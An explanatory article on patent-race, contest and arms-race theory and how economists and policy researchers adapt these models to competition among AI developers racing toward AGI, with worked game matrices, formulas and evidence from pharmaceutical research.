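# Patent-race and arms-race theory in models of the race to AGI

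## What a race model is and which theories it draws on

A race model is a formal model in which rivals choose how fast to pursue a goal that is worth more to whoever reaches it first. Economists built the best-known early examples around 1980 to study firms competing for a patent. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above. The racers in these models are AI companies or states. Much of the mathematics comes from models of patent races and of contests for a prize. The models also draw on ideas from international relations about arms races and about wars that start because each side fears the other.

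### Players, prize, speed and a rule for winning

A race model has four ingredients: players, a prize for arriving first, a way to go faster, and a rule that determines who wins. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, sets out a simple patent race with all four. The players are two or more firms. The first to make an invention receives profits worth V, and the others receive nothing. Each firm can go faster by paying for more research effort. Discovery is partly luck, so the firm that tries hardest can still lose. A firm's chance of being first equals its effort divided by the total effort of all firms. If one firm's effort is 3 and its only rival's is 1, that firm has a three in four chance of winning.

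AGI modellers keep these ingredients but define them differently, especially how a developer gains speed. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers go faster by cutting corners. A developer that follows safety procedures pays a cost and advances at speed 1, while one that ignores them saves the cost and advances at some speed s greater than 1. The first AGI race model, by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), already centred on trading safety for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates that model. Some modellers also drop the finishing line. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give each firm a stream of profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, so a firm can be ahead for years without winning.

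### Prize spread, externality and equilibrium

How hard a racer tries depends on the prize spread, the difference between what it gets by winning and what it gets by losing. Suppose a racer values winning at W and losing at L, wins with probability p, and spends c on the race. Its expected payoff is

pW + (1 − p)L − c = L + p(W − L) − c.

Effort changes p and c but not L, so the return to extra effort depends on W − L. If W = 100 and L = 0, extra effort that raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth 10. If L = 80, the same effort is worth 2, even though the winner still receives 100.

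The spread can be large even for a racer who gains nothing new by winning. Vickers discusses a monopolist racing a would-be entrant for a patent. The monopolist keeps its existing market if it wins, but must share or leave that market if it loses. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) applies this to states racing for a risky technology. In its model, the first to arrive gains and the other suffers a loss, so L is negative.

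An externality is an effect of one party's choice on others that the chooser has no self-interested reason to consider. A firm in a patent race creates one when it raises its effort, because this lowers every rival's chance of winning. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) showed that firms that ignore this loss to their rivals each spend more than would maximise their combined gains.

Modellers predict what racers will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, and a game can have more than one. Three games illustrate both points. In each, players A and B choose either to restrain themselves or to race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

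### Three games

The story behind the prisoner's dilemma has the police holding two suspects apart, each of whom can go free by informing on the other. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives each suspect's ranking: informing alone is best, then mutual silence, then mutual betrayal, and staying silent alone is worst. With racing in the place of informing, the game looks like this:

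| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. A promise to restrain changes nothing unless someone can enforce it, since each side gains by breaking it.

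Real players do not always follow this logic. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the pair did not always betray each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), John Nash objected that how people play a long series of linked rounds does not show what is rational in a single round.

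In the stag hunt, a fable that goes back to Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's payoffs, with restraint standing for the stag and racing for the hare, are these:

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In this game, neither player gains by racing against a restrained rival. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, because a player who restrains alone gets nothing. If A thinks B will restrain with probability q, restraint is worth 4q to A and racing is worth 3, so A should restrain only if q is above three quarters. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets q at one half, will race. Game theorists therefore call mutual racing the risk-dominant equilibrium. Two players who both prefer mutual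 restraint to any other outcome can still end up racing because neither is sure enough that the other will restrain.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, where the one who swerves loses face.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Mutual racing is now the worst outcome for both players. A player does better to yield if it is sure the other will race, and to race if it expects the other to yield, so the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one races and the other yields. Fear of mutual racing is a reason for restraint, but each player also has a reason to appear committed to racing, and if both follow through on that commitment, both end up racing.

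Oye judges cooperation less likely in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt or chicken. The reward for mutual cooperation in the stag hunt, and the danger of mutual defection in chicken, offset the temptation to defect. He also warns that many conflicts fit none of these three games. In Deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, so a race does not mean that the two sides missed a bargain both would have preferred.

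Whether a race is Deadlock or a dilemma can depend on how likely unsafe developers are to lose their winnings. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each, which is Deadlock. A developer that is always unsafe also builds up a risk of losing its winnings. Over the whole game, two always-safe developers can expect 59 each, and two always-unsafe developers can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss. If the risk is below about 13 percent, both do better in the unsafe race. Above that, both would do better if they were safe, although unsafe play still earns more in every round.

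Writers on AI disagree about which game an AGI race resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for language models, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma to describe what advocates of racing believe, but disputes that view. It argues that racing is dangerous to the racer and makes opponents more likely to race, and that the gain from winning may be smaller than people think. If those arguments hold, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a prisoner's dilemma requires racing to be the better choice whatever the rival does.

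### Four older theories and the harms they count

Economists built patent-race models to find out how much competition between firms produces the best research. A race brings the invention sooner, but many firms invest in reaching the same target and only one gets the reward, as the economics website IPdigIT (2014) explains. Loury found that races also create waste because firms keep entering as long as they can expect any profit.

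Contest theory covers rivals who spend effort to win a prize of any kind, such as a promotion for a company's best performer. Its main tool is the contest success function, the formula that turns the contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. Fudenberg and Koh use a version based on Gordon Tullock's 1980 work. Contest theorists study how much contestants will spend and what share of the prize's value they use up competing for it.

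In 1919, Lewis Richardson modeled an arms race with a pair of equations. Each state builds weapons at a rate that depends on the other's stock and on its own population's resistance to the expense. In his model, states react automatically, without strategic choice. An analyst can use the equations to determine whether the build-up levels off or keeps growing.

A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) sought to explain how states that are all satisfied with the status quo can still end up worse off, and he illustrated this partly with the stag hunt. Because no higher authority can enforce agreements between states, restraint that would benefit a state if others joined in may be disastrous if they do not.

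The theories differ in what they count as the harm of racing and in who suffers it:

| Theory | Harm of racing | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Patent races | Duplicated research | Mainly the losing firms; the public still gets the invention |
| Contests | Effort wasted on winning | All contestants, since even the winner pays for its effort |
| Action-reaction arms races | Runaway military spending | The populations of both states |
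| Security dilemma | A war that neither side wanted | Both states, including one that armed only to defend itself |

A patent race produces something useful, and in much of the patent literature the loss comes from research by firms that do not win. Stafford and colleagues say their model differs because the loss comes from a state that deploys a technology before anyone knows how to make it safe, harming both its rival and itself.

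### Two claims about AGI

AGI race modellers make two claims that an ordinary patent race does not need. The first is that whoever builds AGI first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The second is that one racer's careless development may cause a shared disaster, which harms every racer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) combines these claims. In that paper, a sizeable advantage for the winner makes waiting less attractive, while the damage from a failure extends well beyond the racer that failed.

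Modellers assume these things, and a model cannot show that they are true. The assumptions also vary in strength. Stafford and colleagues allow the winner's advantage to be short-lived, as long as it matters enough to drive a race. In *To regulate or not*, cutting corners endangers only the developer that does it, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster permanently ends every firm's profits.

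A feared disaster may also turn out to be impossible. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller thought a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but the worry lasted until the first test in 1945. The United States went ahead anyway, partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building its own bomb.

Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on the probability of disaster and the size of the advantage from racing alone. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are real amounts, and that if anyone races, a disaster wipes out both players' payoffs with probability d. Mutual restraint still yields 3, but racing alone now yields 4(1 − d) on average. That is less than 3 once d exceeds one quarter, which makes the game a stag hunt. If a decisive advantage raised the payoff from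 racing alone to 30, d would have to exceed nine tenths before a player preferred to match its rival's restraint.

If the rival is already racing, however, the disaster doesn't change which choice is better. A player gets 2(1 − d) by racing and 1 − d by holding back, and because both amounts shrink by the same factor, racing is better at any d below 1. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* uses a similar cancellation to argue that fear of coming second will dominate both sides' calculations. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm's choice depends on the level of risk. When the risk is low relative to the profits from going further, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) likewise ties the outcome to the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that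 the disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. When this rate is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level cannot keep up a permanent joint slowdown.

Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange suggesting that some people in the race see it as a stag hunt. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so." A player in a prisoner's dilemma would say no, because racing while rivals pause brings the highest payoff. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that he would prefer a pause, but thought an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach. These answers committed neither man to pausing, and neither could know that his rivals would stop.

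## Patent races: how competition buys speed

Firms racing for a patent can face a prisoner's dilemma even when the race carries no risk of disaster. A simple model of firms spending money to make a discovery sooner shows why.

### Buying a chance of discovery

In the standard model, firms compete for a single prize V, as in Vickers's race. Each firm chooses a hazard rate h, here the yearly rate of discovery rather than of disaster, but cannot choose the date of its discovery. A higher h requires more spending on research.

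Suppose a firm holds h at 0.5. The chance that it is still searching after t years is e^(−ht), so its chance of success within the first year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. Its average wait is 1/h, or two years. Waiting times of this kind follow an exponential distribution. If the firm is still searching after one year, or after ten, its chance of success in the following year is still 39 percent.

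The process is memoryless, so past effort does not affect a firm's chance of success. A firm that has searched for ten years is no closer to the invention than one that started this morning with the same h, and no firm is ahead or behind until one of them wins. Much real research does accumulate, however. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), a firm's hazard rate depends on the total time it has spent on research, so a head start matters.

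The memoryless assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. When firms search independently, their hazard rates add up to a total, H. The average wait for the first discovery is 1/H, and a firm with hazard rate h has an h/H chance of making that discovery. The second formula is the rule from Vickers's race, with the hazard rate as the measure of effort.

A prize also loses value the longer it takes to arrive. Let r be the yearly interest rate. The chance that nobody has won by date t is e^(−Ht), the firm then wins at rate h, and the prize at that date is worth Ve^(−rt) in today's money. Adding this up over all future dates gives the value of the firm's chance at the prize:

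Vh/(r + H).

A rival's effort enters this formula only through H, in the denominator, so it always makes the firm's chance less valuable.

### Paying up front or paying until someone wins

Does a firm work harder when it has more rivals? The answer turns on when it pays for its research.

In Loury's model, a firm pays its whole research budget x at the start, as it would to build a laboratory of a certain size. Its expected profit is Vh/(r + H) − x, where V is the value of the prize, h is the firm's hazard rate (its chance of success per unit of time), H is the total hazard rate across all firms, and r is the discount rate. When another rival enters, the firm becomes less likely to win, but its research cost stays the same. Extra spending now adds less to its expected winnings, so each firm cuts back. The invention still arrives sooner on average, because the newcomer raises the total hazard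 rate by more than the other firms' cuts reduce it.

There is an exception when rivals are few. Loury's equations imply that a firm works harder when rivalry increases if its own hazard rate exceeds its rivals' combined rate plus the interest rate. A firm with no rivals can easily meet that condition, so it may work harder when a first competitor arrives. Among two or more identical firms, none can meet it, because each firm's rate is at most equal to the combined rate of the others.

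Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also assume that firms pay for research up front, so a new rival reduces the return on each firm's research. They find that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, while competition in selling existing products lowers it. They also find that firms may choose research that is too fast but not risky enough.

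Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed the timing of the payment. Their firms pay a fixed cost F to enter, then keep paying x per year until somebody makes the discovery. Expected profit becomes

(Vh − x)/(r + H) − F.

In this version, each firm works harder as rivals join. A new rival again lowers a firm's chance of winning, but it also shortens the race and so reduces how much the firm expects to spend. A slow firm now has more to lose, and it no longer risks a large payment that it cannot recover.

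The change also overturns Loury's finding about laboratory size, which depends on firms paying up front. When research has economies of scale at first, firms in his model enter until expected profit reaches zero, and each ends up with a laboratory too small to reach the lowest cost per unit of hazard. His findings that firms overspend and that too many enter hold under either form of payment.

Research involves some costs that are hard to recover once the race is lost, such as a specialised building, and others that a firm can stop paying, such as salaries and equipment rental. Predicting the effect of another competitor should therefore start with how much of their spending the existing firms can still cancel.

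In all three models a firm decides once how hard to search. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms vary their spending over time. Each firm commits at the outset to a spending schedule for every future date, and Reinganum looked for a Nash equilibrium in these schedules. Firms do not revise their schedules in response to a rival's progress, and in a memoryless race there is no progress to observe before the discovery.

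### A race between two firms

A worked example shows how far racing can drive up speed. Two firms compete for a prize of V = 1, and the interest rate is r = 0.1. As in the model by Lee and Wilde, they pay until someone wins. Holding a hazard rate of h costs h²/2 per year, so doubling the rate costs four times as much. There is no entry fee. Each firm's expected profit is

(h − h²/2)/(0.1 + H).

Take one firm and hold its rival's rate fixed. A small increase in h adds to the numerator at rate 1 − h and to the denominator at rate 1. At the firm's best choice, the ratio of those two rates equals the fraction itself:

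1 − h = (h − h²/2)/(0.1 + H).

The firms are identical, so in equilibrium both choose the same h and H = 2h. Multiplying out gives

1.5h² − 0.9h − 0.1 = 0,

and the positive solution is h = 0.696, or about 0.70. The total hazard rate is 1.39, so the average wait is 1/1.39 = 0.72 years. Each firm's expected profit is 1 − h, or 0.30.

Now suppose the firms choose a common rate that maximises their combined profit, (2h − h²)/(0.1 + 2h). A small increase in h adds 2 − 2h to the numerator and 2 to the denominator. The best joint choice therefore satisfies

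1 − h = (2h − h²)/(0.1 + 2h), which simplifies to h² + 0.1h − 0.1 = 0.

The solution is h = 0.27. The average wait is now 1.85 years, and each firm expects a profit of 0.36. Racing makes the discovery arrive more than twice as fast. Because the money comes sooner, each firm's chance at the prize is worth 0.47 in the race, compared with 0.42 under the joint plan, but its expected research cost rises from 0.06 to 0.16.

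The gap arises because each firm in a patent race ignores the profit it takes from its rivals, an externality economists call business stealing. At the jointly planned rate of 0.27, a small increase in one firm's effort adds as much to its own profit as it takes from its rival's, so a planner who counts both profits has no reason to raise effort further. A firm that counts only its own profit still gains from doing so.

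A rival makes a firm more impatient. Delay costs the two partners only interest, at a rate of 0.1 a year. A racing firm also risks losing the whole prize while it waits, at a rate of 0.70 a year. In the firm's profit formula, this hazard rate is added to the interest rate, so the firm chooses the speed that a firm without rivals would choose at an interest rate of 0.80.

Each firm would gain by breaking an agreement to go slow. If both keep to a speed of 0.27, each expects a payoff of 0.36, but if one races at 0.70, it expects 0.43 and the other 0.22. If both race, each expects 0.30. With only these two speeds to choose from, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, since each does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do worse when both race than when both go slow.

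The same V, r and cost formula also illustrate the disagreement about rivalry. The table varies the number of firms and treats h²/2 as either a single payment at the start or a yearly payment. The two kinds of payment are different amounts of money, so the direction of change down each column matters more than the comparison across a row.

| Firms | Hazard rate of each, paying up front | Average wait | Hazard rate of each, paying until someone wins | Average wait |
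|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 2.50 years | 0.36 | 2.79 years |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 years | 0.70 | 0.72 years |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 years | 0.81 | 0.41 years |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.34 years | 0.95 | 0.11 years |

When firms pay for research up front, the first rival raises a firm's effort and later rivals lower it. When they pay as they go until someone wins, every additional rival raises each firm's effort, though by less each time. In both cases, adding rivals shortens the average wait for a winner.

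### Why a race can still be too slow for society

So far the example counts only the firms' profits. An invention usually also has benefits that its inventor isn't paid for, including those to customers who would have paid more than the price and to other researchers who build on the idea. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of work on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) reports that studies find research returns more to society than to the firms that pay for it. This is partly because of the limits of patents. Several of the studies he cites found that patents give little protection in many industries, because competitors can invent around them or infringe them.

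Extending the example shows how much this matters. Suppose the invention is worth S to society as a whole, while the winner still receives only 1. The racers respond to the prize, so they stay at 0.70. The best rate for society solves

h² + 0.1h − 0.1S = 0.

If S = 2, the best rate is 0.40 and the race is too fast. If S = 10, the best rate is 0.95 and the race is too slow, even though the firms are still taking business from each other. The two errors cancel when S is about 5.5. That figure would change with the interest rate or the cost of research, but the same comparison applies to any patent race. Firms can spend more on research than is good for them and still invest less than would be best for society.

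Weak protection can also mean that more competition leads to less research. In the models above, only one firm gets to use the invention. Gilbert considers the case where several firms can independently discover and use a new production process. Each additional rival then tends to reduce an inventor's market share, and therefore the reward for inventing. He concludes that economists have many models with clear predictions and must work out which one suits a given market.

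### Do drug companies race?

Textbooks often illustrate the patent race with two drug companies chasing the same molecule. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing to Invest?*, tested whether drug companies behave this way. They obtained confidential records from ten large pharmaceutical firms, covering more than 17 years of spending and results in individual research programmes. This detail matters because a company-wide budget combines many different races. The study covers drug discovery but not later development in clinical trials, where rivalry may work differently.

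In OHE's *Risk and Return* (1999), a collection on the economics of the drug industry, Cockburn later explained the tests by comparing a patent race to the Klondike gold rush. News of gold should bring a crowd of prospectors at once, and each nugget that one of them finds should leave fewer for the rest. If drug research worked the same way, firms would raise their spending together and become less productive when their rivals succeeded.

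The firms did not raise their spending in response to each other. Cockburn and Henderson found a very weak correlation between rivals' investment, which disappeared once they controlled for new scientific opportunities. They identified these opportunities partly by tracking the hundred most cited life-science papers of each year, reasoning that an important paper might start a race. Rivals' year-to-year changes in spending were not correlated either. The best predictor of a firm's spending on a programme was its spending on that programme the year before.

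One firm's success also did not use up the opportunities of the others. The researchers measured productivity as important patents per research dollar, counting a patent as important only if the firm had filed it in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. According to Cockburn's account in *Risk and Return*, a firm whose competitors were 10 percent more productive than average was itself about 2 percent more productive than average. Economists call it a spillover when a firm benefits by learning from research that somebody else paid for.

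Of these two findings, stable spending is the weaker evidence against the race models. In an equilibrium of a memoryless race, each firm has already allowed for its rivals' effort and has nothing new to react to until someone wins. A firm that has fallen far behind might also give up, which would further weaken the correlation between rivals' spending. Cockburn and Henderson accept that their results cannot rule out strategic behaviour, since theorists can derive many different spending patterns from it.

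The spillovers are harder to reconcile with a single prize. If only one firm could win, a rival's success should reduce the others' return on their research spending. Cockburn's explanation is that drug research offers many prizes. Squibb patented captopril, an ACE inhibitor, in 1977, and at least a dozen similar drugs followed. Their makers could still patent and sell them. Having several versions may be useful because patients differ in their responses and side effects, though critics call such drugs wasteful copies.

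The sample included only ten firms, but they accounted for about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. Patents are also an imperfect measure of success in an industry that sells drugs. Cockburn and Henderson conclude only that the extreme predictions, in which competition uses up most or all of the prize, probably describe the industry badly. They do not say whether the industry does too much research or too little, because they had no measure of what the research was worth to society.

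### What AGI modellers kept and what they dropped

Some recent AGI models keep the central assumptions of patent-race models, that more resources bring faster progress and that arriving early is rewarded. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) builds on work by Loury and by Dasgupta and Stiglitz, among others. In it, AI labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their models more capable. The labs' arrival dates then determine each lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

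Each additional gain in speed requires more resources than the last, as in the two-firm example. At any given level of capability, Gan's labs must quadruple the computing power they devote to research to double their pace. A lab that cuts the share of its computing power devoted to research from 50 to 25 percent arrives after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is modest partly because the total supply of computing power keeps growing, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each later stage. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of any real lab's speed.

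Models of the race to AGI have largely dropped discovery by luck. In Gan's model, capability grows along a predictable path, and a lab's research share determines its arrival date. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also cannot invest to move faster; they all advance at the same constant pace and decide only when to stop. Technology accumulates in both models, so past effort counts, unlike in a memoryless race.

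The hazard rate has also changed meaning. In a patent race, it is the rate of discovery, so a racer pays to raise it. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, it is the rate of disaster, which faster or further development can increase. This weakens the argument that a race is acceptable because it corrects for underpaid inventors. A high value of S is still a reason to want the technology early, but extra speed may now bring a greater risk of disaster as well as duplicated research.

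Spillovers can also slow an AGI race, an effect Cockburn and Henderson did not find in drug research. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its discoveries immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest for the prize disappears and the labs slow down. Drug companies learned from each other's work but could still patent their own drugs, so each still had something to win. Real AI releases fall between these cases because labs publish late and keep some of their research private.

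## Tullock contests and research tournaments: how effort becomes a chance of winning

In the simplest patent race, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total research effort. Contest theorists apply the same idea to rivals whose effort produces nothing, such as two companies lobbying for a single government licence. One of them will get the licence whatever they spend, so the lobbying only affects which one. Economists call a gain of this kind a rent, and the effort to obtain it rent-seeking. In 1980, Gordon Tullock proposed what became the standard model of rent-seeking.

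### Tullock's formula

Each of n contestants chooses an effort x and pays for it whether it wins or loses. Contestant i wins with probability

pᵢ = xᵢ^m / (x₁^m + … + xₙ^m).

The exponent m sets the contest's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning. At m = 1, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort, as in Vickers's race.

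Suppose one contestant spends x and each of its n − 1 rivals spends y. With a prize of V, its expected profit is

Vx^m/(x^m + (n − 1)y^m) − x.

It should raise x until one more unit of effort adds exactly one unit to its expected winnings:

mVx^(m−1)(n − 1)y^m/(x^m + (n − 1)y^m)² = 1.

Identical contestants choose the same effort in equilibrium. Setting y = x gives

x = mV(n − 1)/n².

With V = 100 and m = 1, two contestants spend 25 each and five spend 16 each. Each of the five spends less because it has less chance of winning, but together they spend 80, compared with 50 for the two. Rent dissipation, the share of the prize that contestants use up, here equals m(n − 1)/n. The expected profit is 25 for each of the two contestants and 4 for each of the five.

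Early writers on rent-seeking expected contestants to spend as much in total as the prize was worth. As *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) recounts, later models with strategic contestants predicted that they would spend less, partly because everyone in those models chose how much to spend at the same time. With a prize of 100, three contestants who choose at the same time spend 67 in total. If they choose in turn and each can see what the earlier ones spent, they spend about 36, 26 and 17, or 79 in total. The first contestant spends heavily to discourage the others.

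The equilibrium formula only works when m is at most n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contestants and 1.25 for five. Above that, contestants who followed it would lose money on average. At m = 3, for example, two contestants would each spend 75 for an even chance of winning 100, so either would do better to spend nothing. But if one spends nothing, the other can win with a tiny effort, and then the first wants to compete again. No fixed pair of efforts is an equilibrium, so the contestants must choose their efforts at random.

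### From a lottery to an auction

The table shows how decisiveness affects two contestants competing for a prize of 100.

| m | Chance of winning with 10 percent more effort than the rival | Equilibrium effort of each | Share of prize used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 2.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 25 | 50% |
| 2 | 54.8% | 50 | 100% |
| 10 | 72.2% | random, averaging 50 | 100% on average |
| Infinity | 100% | random, averaging 50 | 100% on average |

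When m is close to zero, the contest is almost a lottery in which everyone has the same chance of winning, so effort is hardly worthwhile. When m is infinite, it is an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins and every bidder pays its bid. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) uses the standard term "perfectly discriminating" for contests in which the highest effort is certain to win.

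A predictable bid in an all-pay auction is a mistake, because a rival can bid slightly more. When two bidders compete for a prize worth 100, in equilibrium each bids a random amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Against such a rival, a bid of 30 wins 30 percent of the time, so it brings in 30 on average and costs 30. Every other bid in the range also breaks even on average. Together, the bidders spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize, and half the time they spend more.

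Less is wasted when the prize is worth more to one bidder than to the other. If it is worth 100 to one and 60 to the other, neither has a reason to bid above 60. The weaker bidder stays out 40 percent of the time, and the bidders' combined expected spending falls from 100 to 48.

These sums assume that a loser loses only its bid. A further penalty for losing would widen the prize spread and increase spending.

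### Ratios and differences

In Tullock's formula, only the ratio of the efforts matters. Jack Hirshleifer compared this in 1989 with a formula based on the difference between them:

p₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−k(x₁ − x₂))).

Here k measures decisiveness. Suppose one contestant's effort is 2 and the other's is 1. The leader's chance of winning is 67 percent in the ratio form with m = 1 and 73 percent in the difference form with k = 1. If each contestant adds 100 units of effort, the leader's chance falls to just over 50 percent in the ratio form but stays at 73 percent in the difference form.

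The two forms also differ on whether both rivals can spend nothing in equilibrium. In the ratio form they can't, because a contestant who spends nothing is sure to lose to one who spends anything at all. In the difference form they can, even without an agreement, provided k is small enough. With a prize of 100 and k = 0.03, spending 10 against a rival who spends nothing raises the chance of winning from 50 to 57 percent. That gain is worth about 7, less than the 10 it costs.

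Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 that, given some basic requirements, the ratio form follows if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves their chances of winning unchanged. The difference form follows if adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves those chances unchanged.

Both formulas can also be derived by modelling luck. Suppose each contestant's performance is its effort plus a random amount, and the best performance wins. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chances of winning take the difference form. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) explains how a change of scale turns this into Tullock's formula. Performance must then rise with the logarithm of effort, so that every doubling of effort adds the same amount. The less luck varies, the larger m becomes, so a modeller who picks a value for m is making a claim about how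 much luck matters in the contest.

The formula can also give each competitor a share of the prize rather than a chance of winning all of it. Fudenberg and Koh use it this way in their leading example, where the shares determine how much profit each AI firm earns at any moment.

### Prizes for the best result

A patent race ends when somebody reaches a fixed target, whereas a research tournament ends on a fixed date and gives a fixed prize to the best result so far. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway held such a tournament in 1829, offering £500 for the best locomotive. George and Robert Stephenson won with the Rocket, which reached 46 kilometres an hour.

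Sponsors can use a tournament where an ordinary contract would fail. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, considers a sponsor who cannot observe researchers' effort, in a setting where courts cannot verify the quality of their work. A prize fixed in advance avoids both problems. In the model, each firm can pay a set cost in each period to draw an innovation of random quality, and it submits its best one at the deadline. A firm should keep drawing until it has an innovation above a certain quality and then stop.

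Taylor found that free entry is not the best policy for the sponsor, because each researcher puts in less effort as more enter. The sponsor can limit entry and charge a fee. It also has to avoid paying for too much or too little quality, since a better innovation may not be worth the extra research.

Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, extended this work to firms with different research costs. In their version, a firm chooses its total amount of research in advance, and its chance of winning equals its share of all the research, which is Tullock's formula with m = 1. For example, if one firm makes three draws and its rival makes one, each of the four draws is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm wins three times in four. Firms with high costs may do no research, because the low-cost firms have made winning too expensive.

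Under certain conditions, the cheapest way to buy a given amount of research is to admit only two firms. If identical firms pay 1 per draw and a sponsor wants 100 draws in total, it must offer a prize of 200 when two firms compete, but only 125 when five do. The sponsor's net cost is 100 in either case, because it can use entry fees to recover the firms' expected profits, which are 50 each with two firms and 5 each with five.

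When firms have fixed costs, the sponsor does best with only two of them. If every entrant must also spend 10 on equipment, the sponsor has to lower each firm's fee by 10, so its net cost becomes 120 with two firms and 150 with five. The extra firms add equipment without increasing total research. A single firm wouldn't work because it could win without doing any research.

When costs differ, Fullerton and McAfee prove the result on the condition that the ratio of the highest entrant's cost to the average entrant's cost never falls as the sponsor admits more firms, starting with the lowest-cost ones. The sponsor must also find the two firms with the lowest costs, and an ordinary auction for places may not do this. If every successful bidder pays the highest losing bid, a firm bids what a place would be worth if it only just got in. The other entrants would then all have lower costs than it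 does, however low its own are, so a low-cost firm has no clear reason to bid more than a high-cost one.

A large head start can also stop a tournament from producing research. Fullerton and McAfee consider entrants who have equal costs but already hold innovations of different quality. If research costs 1 per draw and the prize is 100, nobody does any more research once the best existing innovation beats about 99 percent of possible draws. The laggards have too little chance of catching up, and the leader has no reason to improve.

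### When the three models are the same

Two games are strategically equivalent if the same choices give the players the same payoffs, so they also have the same equilibria. In *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, Baye and Hoppe (2003) established conditions under which patent races and innovation tournaments are equivalent to Tullock contests. When those conditions hold, economists can apply results about one of these games to the others.

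Loury's patent race, with payment up front, shows how this works. A firm with hazard rate h out of a total of H has expected winnings of Vh/(r + H), which can also take this form:

(h/H) × VH/(r + H).

The fraction h/H is the firm's chance of winning, as in a Tullock contest. The rest is the value of the prize discounted for the expected wait, which shortens as total effort rises. So in general, a patent race is a Tullock contest whose prize grows with the contestants' efforts. If the hazard rate is proportional to spending and firms are so patient that r is close to zero, the prize is V and the race is a Tullock contest with m = 1.

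We can test this approximation on the worked example for patent races, where doubling the hazard rate cost four times as much, which corresponds to m = ½. Tullock's formula predicts hazard rates per firm of 0.50 with two firms, 0.47 with three and 0.30 with ten. The exact solutions, with an interest rate of 10 percent, were 0.50, 0.46 and 0.30. The approximation fails for a single firm. The formula predicts no effort because the firm has no rivals, but the exact rate was 0.40 because even a monopolist benefits from being paid sooner.

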